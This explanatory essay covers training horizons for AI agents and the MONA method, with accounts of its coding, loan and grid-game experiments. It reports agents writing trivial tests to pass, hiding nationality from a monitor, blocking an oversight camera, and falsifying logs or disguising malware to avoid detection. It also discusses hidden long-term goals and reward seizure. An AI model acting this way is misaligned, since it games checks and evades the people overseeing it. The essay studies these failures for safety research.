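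The critic who wrote the longest reply agreed with much of this. Language models learn to predict one word at a time, yet they understand much about how events unfold over months and years, and the critic expected that understanding to keep improving without longer horizons. The critic saw most planning as ordinary short-range thinking applied to a long-range question. But the critic expected that developers could quickly fine-tune such a model to pursue distant goals. A developer who respects a horizon limit might then lose very little capability, while a rival could gain whatever extra ability training on long-term outcomes offers by adding a small amount of it at the end.

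Barak and Edelman also hoped it might be possible to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system. Their example was Stockfish, a chess program that borrowed ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player. The critic did not think this counted as a successful extraction and could not see how to do one even in principle. Edelman conceded that extraction would probably be extremely hard.

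Short-horizon training should also discourage some kinds of scheming. Suppose a programming agent writes the tests that its own future code must pass. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and then collect high rewards on every later task. Training that scores each task separately never reinforces that plan. Barak and Edelman saw the same effect in GPT-3, an early language model. A text that repeats "blah" forever becomes very easy to predict after about ten repetitions, so a model that maximised its total score over a long text might accept a few bad scores to start the repetition. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored each word separately, on text that people had written.

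The critic was not fully reassured, because an agent that acquired a long-term goal during training would also want high scores, to stop training from changing the goal. Its behaviour would look the same as that of an agent that cared only about the score. The critic gave a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes. Edelman replied that training should usually favour short-term goals, because it improves an agent with a short-term goal directly over many attempts, whereas an agent with a hidden long-term goal has to reason its way to a high score in each attempt.

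Barak now works on OpenAI's alignment team as well as at Harvard, and his view of what AI can do has changed. In 2022, he and Edelman expected AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields over the next few decades. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he expected AI to reach general human ability, in technical terms, within two to four years. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he calls an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry "clearly a model that can conceive and execute long-term plans". A summary of its reasoning runs to 125 pages.

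This contradicts the 2022 argument less than it may seem to. He and Edelman claimed only that AI would have no great advantage at long-range strategy, not that such a model was impossible. A mathematical refutation, however much planning it takes, is a finished piece of work that others can check.

Barak's grounds for optimism about safety have shifted too. The 2022 essay relied on short-term systems having no long-term goals, while the 2026 essay relies more on how models behave. He reports that current models misread instructions, cut corners and overstep limits, but that these failures are related to the task and mostly don't serve a hidden goal. He calls this bounded misalignment, and thinks it lets developers use models to monitor one another. He accepts that scheming may still emerge as models become more capable. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that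 alignment is improving, but not fast enough for the higher stakes.

### Services and reusable parts

A company could get long-range results by combining many agents that each only have to be good at a short task. Eric Drexler proposed a large-scale version of this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that advanced AI could consist of services that each perform a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could keep improving without any single agent that pursues plans of its own. Ought places Drexler's proposal between process-based and outcome-based approaches, because each service has a clear role but developers train it on the results it gets in that role. Each service's feedback horizon would then be about as long as its task.

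Barak described how this might work in a software company. One AI proposes a feature and names the measure it should improve, such as how fast a page loads. Others write the code, look for bugs, release the feature and evaluate it. Each has its own objective, and the managers need to understand the measure but not the code. Human leaders still set the long-range strategy.

His critic compared the managers to people with no technical knowledge overseeing the senior engineers who build Amazon, if those engineers cared only about looking good that day. The engineers would criticise one another's proposals and suggest tests, but their overseers would have little chance of telling who was right. Human companies cope with this problem by building up trust in experts over many years. The critic was still fairly optimistic that such a system could work somewhat beyond human level, and wanted researchers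 to find out how far.

Vendrov also used his robotic arm example to make an economic case for separate parts. He noted that sharing networks between products saves money only while training costs more than running the system. A company that uses a network billions of times may find it cheaper to train a smaller one for that single purpose.

Language processing already works partly this way, since most companies adapt someone else's language model instead of training their own from scratch. Vendrov was not sure whether an adapted model would be as safe as a process-based system or as risky as an outcome-based one. His doubt weakens the economic argument for a horizon limit, because sharing the expensive part of training saves money whatever the horizon, and each company can still train its own copy on final results.

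Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay gave a different reason to expect separate parts to win. The reader argued that there will always be too little data for long-range predictions, and that dividing a problem leaves fewer possibilities to search. The critic answered that machine learning had been moving away from such division. A single language model has information about code, servers and customers, as a human employee does, and many tasks draw on all three at once. Experiments on splitting tasks can test this disagreement directly.

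### How a short horizon can grow longer

A developer may also lengthen the horizon without meaning to build a long-range agent. In the critic's example, a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for what happens in the first hour after release. This works better than judging the code before release, but it rewards software that hides its faults, for instance by falsifying logs or deleting user complaints. Weeks later, the company discovers the tampering, marks those cases as failures and trains on them.

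The AI may now learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company would discover within weeks. Either way, the feedback horizon has grown from an hour to several weeks. In the second case, the AI has a reason to deceive the company for much longer. The critic guessed that tampering had a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

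Edelman doubted that companies would ignore the danger. He argued that some of the tampering would be discovered and that it would harm the company that used the AI, much as dishonest accounting does. Another reader feared that companies would train away each problem they noticed and take its disappearance as proof that they had solved it.

A horizon limit would bar the company from training on what it discovered weeks later. The company would instead have to make the logs harder to falsify or give its overseer better tools for spotting tampering within the hour. It could still stop using a model it caught tampering, but if it kept replacing models until one seemed honest, it would be selecting partly for the ability to avoid getting caught.

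## The view that the loss is worth bearing where stakes are high

Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA, their method for limiting the horizon, will miss some excellent plans, but they think this is probably a worthwhile trade for AI systems far more capable than people. They compare the strategies an overseer can evaluate to the ground lit by a spotlight at night. Much safety research tries to widen the beam, while MONA removes the agent's incentive to step outside it.

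Suppose a company lets its agent follow plans that no overseer understands. Nine out of ten such plans earn an extra $1 million, and the tenth loses $5 million. The company gains $400,000 per plan on average, so a rule against such plans would cost it money. If the tenth plan loses $20 million instead, the company loses $1.1 million per plan on average, and the rule saves money even though the good plans earn as much as before. In practice nobody knows these odds, because people who can't understand a plan often can't tell whether it will make or lose money.

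### Foresight without waiting for results

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training maximises the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the task. The simplest horizon limit keeps only the first term of that sum, the immediate reward r(t). In the product programme, that would discourage the rebuild of the payment system in month three. MONA therefore adds a term A(t), the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, so the agent maximises

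r(t) + A(t)

Suppose the rebuild scores −2 for the delay, while adding features scores 1. If the overseer values the later benefits at 5 for the rebuild and 1 for the features, the totals are 3 and 2. Training then favours the rebuild, and nothing that happens after month three can change either total.

To apply this to a language model, the training program cuts each rollout into separate one-step attempts, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and runs a standard algorithm on them. The approval can come from a formula, a model of human preferences or a long research project, but the overseer should not base it on the action's actual result. The overseer can also ask the agent to explain its action first, although this gives the agent another chance to mislead.

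An intermediate version counts real rewards for M steps and leaves the rest to the overseer:

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + … + γ^(M−1)·r(t+M−1) + A

Here A is the overseer's estimate of the prospects at the end of those M steps. M = 1 gives MONA, and setting M to the length of the whole task gives ordinary training. With monthly steps and M = 6, training would evaluate the agent's decision in month three using real results through month eight, but would not count a reward received in month nine.

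When M is above 1, rewards past the cutoff can still influence earlier behaviour indirectly. Rewards in month nine affect what the agent learns to do in month eight, and its behaviour in month eight affects the total for month three. Farquhar and colleagues expect this influence to be milder than in ordinary training, but they say it is hard to predict.

### What the theorem rules out

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the agent's incentives with a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each action, state and reward and an arrow wherever one affects another. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. It has this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the action's score.

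Suppose the agent changes the rule for counting revenue in month two so that cancellable contracts will raise its profit in month seventeen. In a causal diagram of ordinary training, arrows run from the rule change through every later month to the final profit, so the agent has a control incentive on everything along the way. Under MONA, the profit in month seventeen still depends on the rule change, but it doesn't count toward the score for month two. The theorem states that a MONA agent has a control incentive only on the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the approval.

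A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post compared this to economic models in which each generation maximises its own welfare. A generation can predict what the next one will do, but it gains nothing by making its successors better off. Similarly, the agent in month two might know how to set up a large profit for month seventeen but have no incentive to do so.

The agent still has an incentive to control approval, so it benefits from misleading the overseer about the present step. The theorem also describes what training rewards, which may differ from the goals the agent ends up with. And removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour, because steps that each look good to the overseer might still add up to a hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider an agent much less likely to find a serious hack by accident in this way than through training that searches for one.

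They also show that a longer horizon does not always lead to a higher score. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent with a one-step horizon happens to take a path that scores 91 points. An agent with a two-step horizon takes a path that looks better over those two steps but ends at −91. Only a horizon that covers the whole task guarantees the highest total.

### Three experiments

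Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the two tasks with language models, both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the reward for the second step back to the first. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from the feedback horizon.

The coding task used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests that a correct solution should pass, and then wrote the program. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the difficult cases. The program's reward depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The agent could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivial tests and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. The researchers trained the agent on 649 problems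 and kept another 500 for evaluation, with separate tests to measure the programs' true quality.

Ordinary training taught the agent to cheat in this way. The agent earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. It also tried trivial tests during training, but they earned no extra reward in the first step, so training did not reinforce them.

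If we measure capability by working programs, the horizon limit increased capability in this task. But a company without the separate tests would have seen only that the MONA agent scored lower. A company with the tests could have trained on them directly and perhaps avoided the problem. MONA is meant for work where nobody can write such tests, and its advantage would be hardest to demonstrate there.

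The starting point was also artificial. Because Gemini was already so good at these problems that training had little room to improve it, the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected the training in subtle ways.

In the loan task, the agent rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten version alone. A monitor, also a language model, penalised any mention or hint of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

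The ordinary agent scored well above that, close to the maximum, and the monitor hardly ever objected. The agent had learned to pass the nationality to itself in a form that the monitor missed. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. Hiding the information would have helped only in the second step, and MONA did not reward the first step for results in the second.

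The MONA agent predicts repayment with about 70% accuracy, against nearly 100% without MONA. A bank that cared only about accuracy would see this as a large loss, but one that must not use nationality would see it as the effect of obeying that rule.

The third task was a simple game on a 4×4 grid, with rollouts of up to 50 steps. The grid held two boxes and had a hole in one corner. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points for each step that didn't push one in. The researchers wanted it to push in only one box, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. The researchers calculated approval from how promising each situation was for an agent that played as intended.

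With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent played as intended. With longer horizons, it increasingly learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with short horizons failed more often, and good performance required a longer horizon. Even with large errors, at least one horizon was long enough for strong performance but too short for hacking. In this game, lengthening the horizon tended to raise both performance and hacking.

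The safe range grew when the researchers made the hack harder by requiring more boxes to block the camera. Outside a game, though, developers won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon. MONA also worked on an agent that had already learned to hack by always blocking the camera. Training it to play as intended took about as many steps as training a new agent.

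The researchers chose all three tasks because hacking would be easy to see. They had tried more realistic tasks, but at the time they struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. The results are therefore good evidence that shortening the horizon can remove a hack, but much weaker evidence of how much MONA would reduce capability on everyday work, where hacking may be rare.

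### Where the approval comes from

MONA loses its protection if the approval depends too much on real results. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the product programme, they would work like this:

1. The overseer imagines running the rest of the programme personally and judges whether the rebuild would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the rebuild will be if the agent stays in charge, without seeing what the agent does next.
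3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer completes the programme in a realistic simulation, or in reality, and judges the rebuild by the result.
5. The agent completes the programme in a simulation, and the overseer judges the rebuild by that result.
6. The agent completes the programme in reality, and the overseer calculates the approval from the final profit exactly as ordinary training would.

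If overseers judge each step by imagining that they will carry out the whole programme themselves, they can approve only steps that fit a plan they could carry out, which is very restrictive. Predicting how useful a step will be to the agent is less restrictive. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it for the approval in their language-model experiments.

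A better predictor can create a new problem. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that the agent had hidden the nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve of the hack. If the overseer completes the programme, in a simulation or in reality, the approval does not reward hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to carry out, but the agent can still gain by nudging the overseer into completing a hack without realising it. If the agent completes it in a simulation, the approval discourages only hacks that depend on something missing from the simulation. If the agent completes it in reality, MONA becomes ordinary training and offers no protection.

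Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-based approval in the loan task. After the agent rewrote an application, a fixed model made the decision, and approval depended on whether that decision was correct. The agent could no longer gain by helping its later self, but it could gain by helping the fixed model, and it soon learned to pass on the nationality again. A one-step horizon therefore does not prevent this behavior if approval depends on the result of the second step.

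This is a problem for semi-myopia, in which the overseer waits to see what happens before rating each action. It also complicates the lesson from the shopping chatbots, which gave better advice when the ratings came after a simulated purchase. Farquhar and colleagues see such hindsight as a remedy for flattery within a single reply, but for very capable agents they think it will be safer to combine foresight with other ways to catch single-step hacks.

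Shah would allow a little hindsight when an agent uses a computer. He would let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, such as the page that opens, because this seems safe and prevents simple mistakes. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, the agent can go back and click the booking link. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful, and he took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

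The approval in the grid game, Camera Dropbox, came from an exact calculation that no real overseer could make. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up, examined what happens when a program has to learn the approval from examples. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for their neural-network agents. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and played as intended 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and played as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath did not repeat those runs, but did rerun the simpler version of the game that calculates the best actions exactly.

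Heath then trained two classifiers to estimate the probabilities that the agent would play as intended and that it would hack. The difference between these probabilities served as the approval. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time.

We can't tell from Heath's result whether MONA stays safe with learned approval. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. More training might have produced a capable agent or brought the hacking back.

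### Hacks that take only one step

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, the agent could write a program that listed each test and its expected answer. Some MONA agents did this, though a penalty for long programs removed any advantage in doing so. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect, because a single action gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation.

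A recent experiment shows that scores for individual steps can also go wrong gradually. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with both a reward for the finished result and a judge's score for each turn. The judge's scores encouraged good habits, such as inspecting the video and reflecting on the work. After the thirtieth round of training, those scores kept rising while the reward for the result fell, possibly because the agent used so many of its limited turns on these habits that it had too few left for editing.

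The developers reduced the problem by gradually lowering the weight of the judge's scores to zero and finishing training on results alone. A strict horizon limit would rule out that remedy. The experiment didn't test MONA, because results counted throughout. But the same overuse could happen under MONA if an overseer rewarded each inspection without considering how many turns remained. The overseer would then have to notice the problem and change what it approved of.

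### Move 37 and the price of caution

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players at first, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have rejected it, so Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

Surprising moves are safe to reward in Go because the rules determine exactly who has won. A surprising business plan that produces a high profit may be brilliant, or it may have created conditions in which the profit figure no longer measures what the company cares about. MONA discourages both kinds of plan, and Farquhar and colleagues don't think people will always be able to tell them apart.

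MONA does not limit an agent to what people can do themselves. If the approval matches the true value of acting perfectly from then on, MONA produces a perfect agent. If it matches the results an expert would get by taking over after the present step, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose the expert's action or one with better expected results. Both proofs assume exact approval and exact optimization. An agent could also work faster than its overseer, or come up with a new strategy and explain why it would work.

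A reader suggested that letting the overseer choose the actions might be simpler. The authors replied that the MONA agents' true scores rose during training, even in the loan task, where the overseer was the same model as the untrained agent. The agents had therefore learned to do better than that model did when it acted directly. Part of the reward came from outside the model, such as whether the loan decision was correct, but the authors think this would be true of real training too.

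Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they considered too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the loss. Shah added that there was not much serious reward hacking at the time, let alone the multi-step kind. They advised developers to first monitor their agents more closely and correct the reward when they noticed a hack. This works only while developers can recognise bad behaviour, find a fix, and replace the agent before it does serious harm. They expect those conditions to fail as agents become more capable.

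Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for cases where even rare, hidden failures would be unacceptable. Suppose an agent trained to earn money starts emailing malicious software, and a scanner detects it. If developers penalise the agent for each detection and continue ordinary training, the agent may learn to disguise the software. Farquhar and colleagues compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which can leave the resistant bacteria behind. Under MONA, the agent would gain nothing by disguising the software unless that also made the action look better to the overseer.

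They draw firmer advice from the loan experiment. Anyone who uses a monitor's verdict as part of the reward should avoid training over the full horizon unless they can tolerate an agent that hides its reasoning. Heath proposes studying similar problems in finance, where a trading agent might make small, steady gains while building up a hidden risk of disaster. The risk dashboard would correspond to the camera.

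Google DeepMind (2025) described MONA as research toward keeping the long-term planning of AI systems understandable to people as the technology improves. A developer worried about disasters could see that as worth a loss of performance, but its rivals might not accept the same loss.

### Short-sighted training and long-sighted goals

Ngo and Shah disagree about the value of short-sighted training, but they agree that it need not produce short-sighted thinking. An agent that wants approval for the rebuild has to predict what the overseer will think about month twelve, which may require thinking about month twelve itself. Ngo pointed out that with ideal feedback, the agent needs the same knowledge under both kinds of training, because it has to estimate each action's long-term value either to predict the approval or to earn the later rewards.

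Shah therefore saw the main benefits in the incentives rather than in short-sighted thinking. Ngo doubted that these incentives would prevent serious tampering. Tampering with a reward is difficult, so an agent would probably do it only on purpose, and he saw little reason to expect short-sighted training to keep an agent from developing that intention.

Training directly pressures an agent to care about an action's consequences only within a certain period after the action, which Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode. If training lasts from January to July, the episode can't exceed six months, because no later event can affect the training. But the agent's goals can extend further. An agent trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes might learn to want as many as possible over all time. During training, both goals could produce much the same behaviour.

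Evolution is a rough precedent. It has been running for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about the very distant future.

The incentivized episode can also be longer than developers think. Carlsmith describes a test in which an agent can each day either take 1 point or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Simple agents trained only on the present day's reward usually learn to take the point, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) reports exceptions. One was Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings. With certain settings, it sometimes learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though it ignored future rewards. Carlsmith attributes this to the fact that an agent that often gives also often receives, so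 it comes to associate giving with high-reward days.

Selection among agents can have a similar effect. In population-based training, several agents learn in parallel, and the program periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In one version of the test, this too favoured giving. A company that trained ten agents on next-step approval and kept the one that earned the most after a year would add a year-long selection process to its one-step training. Carlsmith notes that such selection may exert much weaker pressure than training's direct adjustments. Even so, a strict horizon limit would have to cover how developers choose between agents as well as how they train each one.

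Carlsmith thinks long episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. An agent trained on results over a month still isn't under direct pressure to care about the following year. But it gets more practice at reasoning about the future, a skill that a long-range schemer would also need. If it cares only about its reward, it also has an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would succeed and increase its reward within the month.

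Short episodes don't necessarily avoid the problem. Carlsmith considers developers who reward short-term behaviour according to whether they expect it to bring long-term profit, which is very close to foresight approval. The agent might learn to seek approval or to want the long-term profit itself. In the second case, the length of the episode doesn't limit how far ahead the goal reaches. Forecasts also make it harder to distinguish a good goal from a bad one. An overseer may expect a plan to make the company successful in three years but be unable to tell whether it will also harm outsiders, which the real results could show.

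However, if the overseer judges well and is hard to manipulate, an agent that sincerely pursues the right long-term goal will already get high ratings and gain little by gaming them. Carlsmith still thinks both long episodes and short episodes aimed at long-term results increase the risk of scheming. Foresight approval is therefore not clearly better than outcome feedback at preventing long-term goals. It has a clearer advantage if the agent ends up caring about its reward, because an agent rewarded with approval for today's action gains nothing from a plot that succeeds next month.

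Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with long-term goals of its own might take a single action that commits its later selves to those goals. MONA gives the agent no incentive to do so, but training might still produce such an agent for other reasons.

### The protection that remains

Next-step approval given without access to later results removes the reward for preparing a hack that pays off later, even if the agent thinks far ahead. The hacks that remain should usually do less damage. Carlsmith notes that an agent that fools its overseer for immediate reward will produce plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans designed to take control. Farquhar and colleagues likewise expect single-step hacks to result mostly in useless behaviour.

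This depends on keeping each step small. If one step lets the agent write and release an entire payment system, it can do serious harm before anyone rates the next action. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't cause unacceptable harm within it, with a margin for safety. An agent far more capable than people could need very short steps, and nobody knows how short.

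Carlsmith thinks agents with short-term goals could still do much of the work needed to make AI safe. They could write research papers, run brief experiments, look for bugs and test security, under supervision over fairly short periods. People would remain responsible for considering the long-term effects. He doubts the common argument that such work requires an AI with ambitious long-term goals, though he grants that some tasks may be too hard for people to check.

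He also worries that people could easily turn a powerful short-term agent into a dangerous long-term one. Someone might ask it for the next step toward a distant goal, carry out that step automatically, and repeat without anyone checking. The agent would still be trained with a one-step horizon, but the system built around it would pursue a long-term goal.

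## What it costs to train on results that arrive late

If training on late results is slow or wasteful, a developer gives up little by accepting a horizon limit. Late results are hard to train on because a single reward at the end of a long task provides little information about the many actions before it, and because the developer has to wait for it. Researchers have found good remedies for the first problem, but the wait is harder to avoid once results take months.

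### Why a single final reward teaches less as tasks grow

Because GRPO compares attempts within a group, the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, this happens to a group of G attempts with probability (1 − p)^G. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculated in *TEV* that, with groups of eight, an agent wastes 66% of its groups if it succeeds 5% of the time and 92% if it succeeds 1% of the time. A group with one success is only a little better, because GRPO penalizes an attempt that nearly succeeded as much as one that made no progress.

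Success becomes rarer as tasks grow, since more things have to go right. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, proved how quickly this weakens training. They consider a task with n points that the agent must reach, such as the lemmas in a proof. It reaches each point with probability p, provided it has already reached the earlier points that this one depends on. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average adjustment that an attempt makes to the agent, divided by how much that adjustment varies at random from one attempt to the next. With a single reward at the end, the ratio shrinks in proportion to

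p^(n/2)

Only successful attempts produce an adjustment, so the average adjustment is proportional to the success rate, p^n. The random variation falls more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the success rate. The ratio of the average to the variation is therefore proportional to p^(n/2).

If p is 0.9, the formula gives 0.59 with 10 points and 0.0052 with 100 points, which is about 115 times less. Averaging over more attempts improves the ratio only by the square root of their number, so with 100 points the agent needs about 115², or 13,000, times as many attempts to learn equally reliably. The success rate also falls by a factor of about 13,000, from 35% to about one in 38,000.

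The theorem assumes that p is the same for every point, that the chances are independent, and that the agent cannot recover from a miss. Real agents often notice a failed step and try again. The obstacle also shrinks as models improve and p rises, as in Barak and Edelman's calculation about dead ends.

Fu and colleagues tested the theorem on small language models. One task consisted of several separate arithmetic puzzles, and the model earned the final reward only if it solved them all. Another required a chain of operations on a grid of numbers, with each operation depending on the one before. They compared giving only the final reward with rewarding each part in the turn when the model completed it. In both tasks, the advantage of rewarding each part grew with the number of parts, though more slowly in the chain, as the theorem predicts.

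Long tasks also add noise because GRPO scores every action against the average result for the whole task, even after the agent's prospects have changed. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent searching for information. After a successful search, the agent will probably find the answer, so even a poor next action tends to precede a success and earn credit. In their experiment, the gap between the fixed average and the agent's real prospects could grow large as they allowed more turns.

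### How many bits a long attempt can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord measured the problem in bits of information in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025). He estimated that a model learning to predict text gets about 3 bits from each token for most of training. A pass or fail at the end of a task gives at most one bit, however long the task was. It gives a full bit only when the agent succeeds half the time, and at a success rate of 1% it gives an average of 0.08 bits.

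Ord guessed that a model of the time used about a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. If so, training on such tasks would yield less than one bit of information per million tokens, roughly a millionth of what predicting text yields for the same computation. For projects that last a month, he quotes the writer Steve Newman, who calls one bit of learning per month "a slow way to make progress."

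These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord lists reasons not to rely on them too heavily. Developers can score partial success, which gives more than one bit. Some bits are also more valuable than others, since knowing whether a plan worked matters more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He suspects the main loss is in breadth, and that models become very good at the tasks they train on but gain fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. If so, training on the results of product launches might improve an agent's launches without making it better at mergers.

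*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a companion paper by Ord, estimates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. Ord's scaling estimate is also separate from the claim that training is short of information. A constant shortage multiplies the computation needed for every improvement by the same factor, but doesn't by itself make later improvements harder to get than earlier ones.

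### Rollouts that last for hours

Developers already train on tasks far longer than those Ord had in mind. *QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trained its flagship model, Qwen 3.8, to build whole software repositories from written descriptions. One attempt can take hours, hundreds of exchanges between the model and its tools, and nearly a million tokens. Another model scores the finished code using independently written tests, and the attempt receives a single reward. The feedback horizon is therefore as long as the attempt, which fits Shah's remark that developers were training over periods of at most a week.

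Slow attempts leave a lot of expensive hardware idle. Each update to the model used 32 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and the attempts at a task could not be compared until all 16 had scores. For the flagship model, 61% of these groups of 16 took at least four hours. If all the chips alternate between running attempts and training, most of them sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. If the developer reserves some chips for training alone, those chips sit idle until data arrives.

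Alibaba's system, QwenGyre, moves chips to training as attempts finish, while the remaining attempts keep running on the other chips. It also scores the work completed when an attempt runs out of time, so a long attempt may still be useful even if it doesn't finish. The flagship model's 48 updates took 75 hours, compared with 91 hours when all the chips switched together and 135 hours with a fixed division of chips. Over those updates, the model's score on NL2RepoBench, a test of building repositories, rose from 52.5% to 58.5%.

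The run used 24,576 attempts. If each had been scored only as pass or fail, they would have supplied at most three kilobytes of information. The actual scores were more detailed, but the gain still supports Ord's caveat that a few well-chosen bits can matter a great deal.

Alibaba compared ways of scheduling the same training, and none of them used a shorter feedback horizon, so the comparison doesn't show how much capability a horizon limit would have sacrificed. An overseer who judged each design decision in advance might have achieved more than six points, or fewer, for the same money. The run does show that a leading developer can train on results that arrive hours later, and that engineering can remove much of the delay.

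Developers could also be more selective about which attempts they run. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, proposes predicting how much the agent would learn from a task before running it, then using computation where the expected gain per unit of computation is highest. This is still an open problem for long tasks, because neither the number of tokens nor the final reward measures how much the agent learns from an attempt.

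### Rewarding progress toward the result

The most direct way to compensate for a weak final reward is to reward the agent for partial progress. In Fu and colleagues' method, a language model breaks a known solution to each training problem into intermediate results. Another model reads the agent's attempt and judges how many of those results the agent has reached by the end of each segment. Each segment then earns a reward for the increase in that number.

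They compared this with other rewards on artificial maths problems of three lengths, measured by the number of links between the given facts and the answer. The table shows how often a small model solved the problems after the same amount of training.

| Reward used in training | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
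| Whether each segment is logically sound | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Progress, totalled over the attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, crediting progress to each segment did slightly worse than rewarding the final answer, but on problems of length 16 it did about five times as well. Rewarding sound logic did badly at every length, presumably because a step can be correct and still not help solve the problem. Next-step approval could fail in the same way if the overseer only checks each step for mistakes, so the overseer also has to judge whether the step will help.

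Progress rewards also worked on competition problems so hard that the untrained model failed all 16 attempts. Training on final answers could use only about 0.2% of the attempts, while training on progress could use about 95%. The benefit was less clear on more ordinary problems. Compared with training on final answers, progress rewards raised the score on one outside competition from 35.4% to 37.9% but lowered it on another from 56.0% to 53.5%.

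The method needs a solution to every training problem before training starts. Fu and colleagues got their solutions from a stronger model, but a company can't do that for a product launch nobody has carried out.

Hu and colleagues, at Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, avoid needing a solver by creating the answer first. For example, a program generates the complete and correct records of a retail company, then damages the files in known ways. The agent has to build a clean database from the damaged files. Because the correct result of every intermediate stage is known, the program can check the agent's work against it after each turn and give a progress score between 0 and 1.

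In one test, 192 attempts at this task all earned a final reward of zero, so every group would have been useless for training on final rewards alone, but the progress scores differed within every group. In a separate comparison on a small model, adding progress rewards cut the compute for each training update from 16.7 to 9.0 GPU-hours (hours of one chip's time) and raised the average score on 18 difficult computing and maths tasks from 0.25 to 0.29. The model trained with progress rewards fully solved two of the tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with one for the model trained on final rewards, so the reduction in compute is better established than the gain in skill.

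### When a progress reward changes the goal

An agent can collect progress rewards without finishing the job. If a task has ten intermediate points, an agent that reaches nine and then fails could earn more than one that finds a shortcut to the goal and passes only three. Fu and colleagues prevent this by awarding all ten points to any attempt that reaches the goal. Only an agent that succeeds can then earn the maximum total, and they prove that the best policy is the same as under the final reward alone.

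The proof assumes that some policy can reach the goal every time. Without that assumption, an agent may score higher on average by always stopping short of the goal than by trying to reach it. An agent that reaches the goal in half its attempts and scores zero in the rest averages five points out of ten, while one that always stops at the ninth point averages nine. Even the best manager cannot be sure of reaching most business goals, so this guarantee would not cover the product programme.

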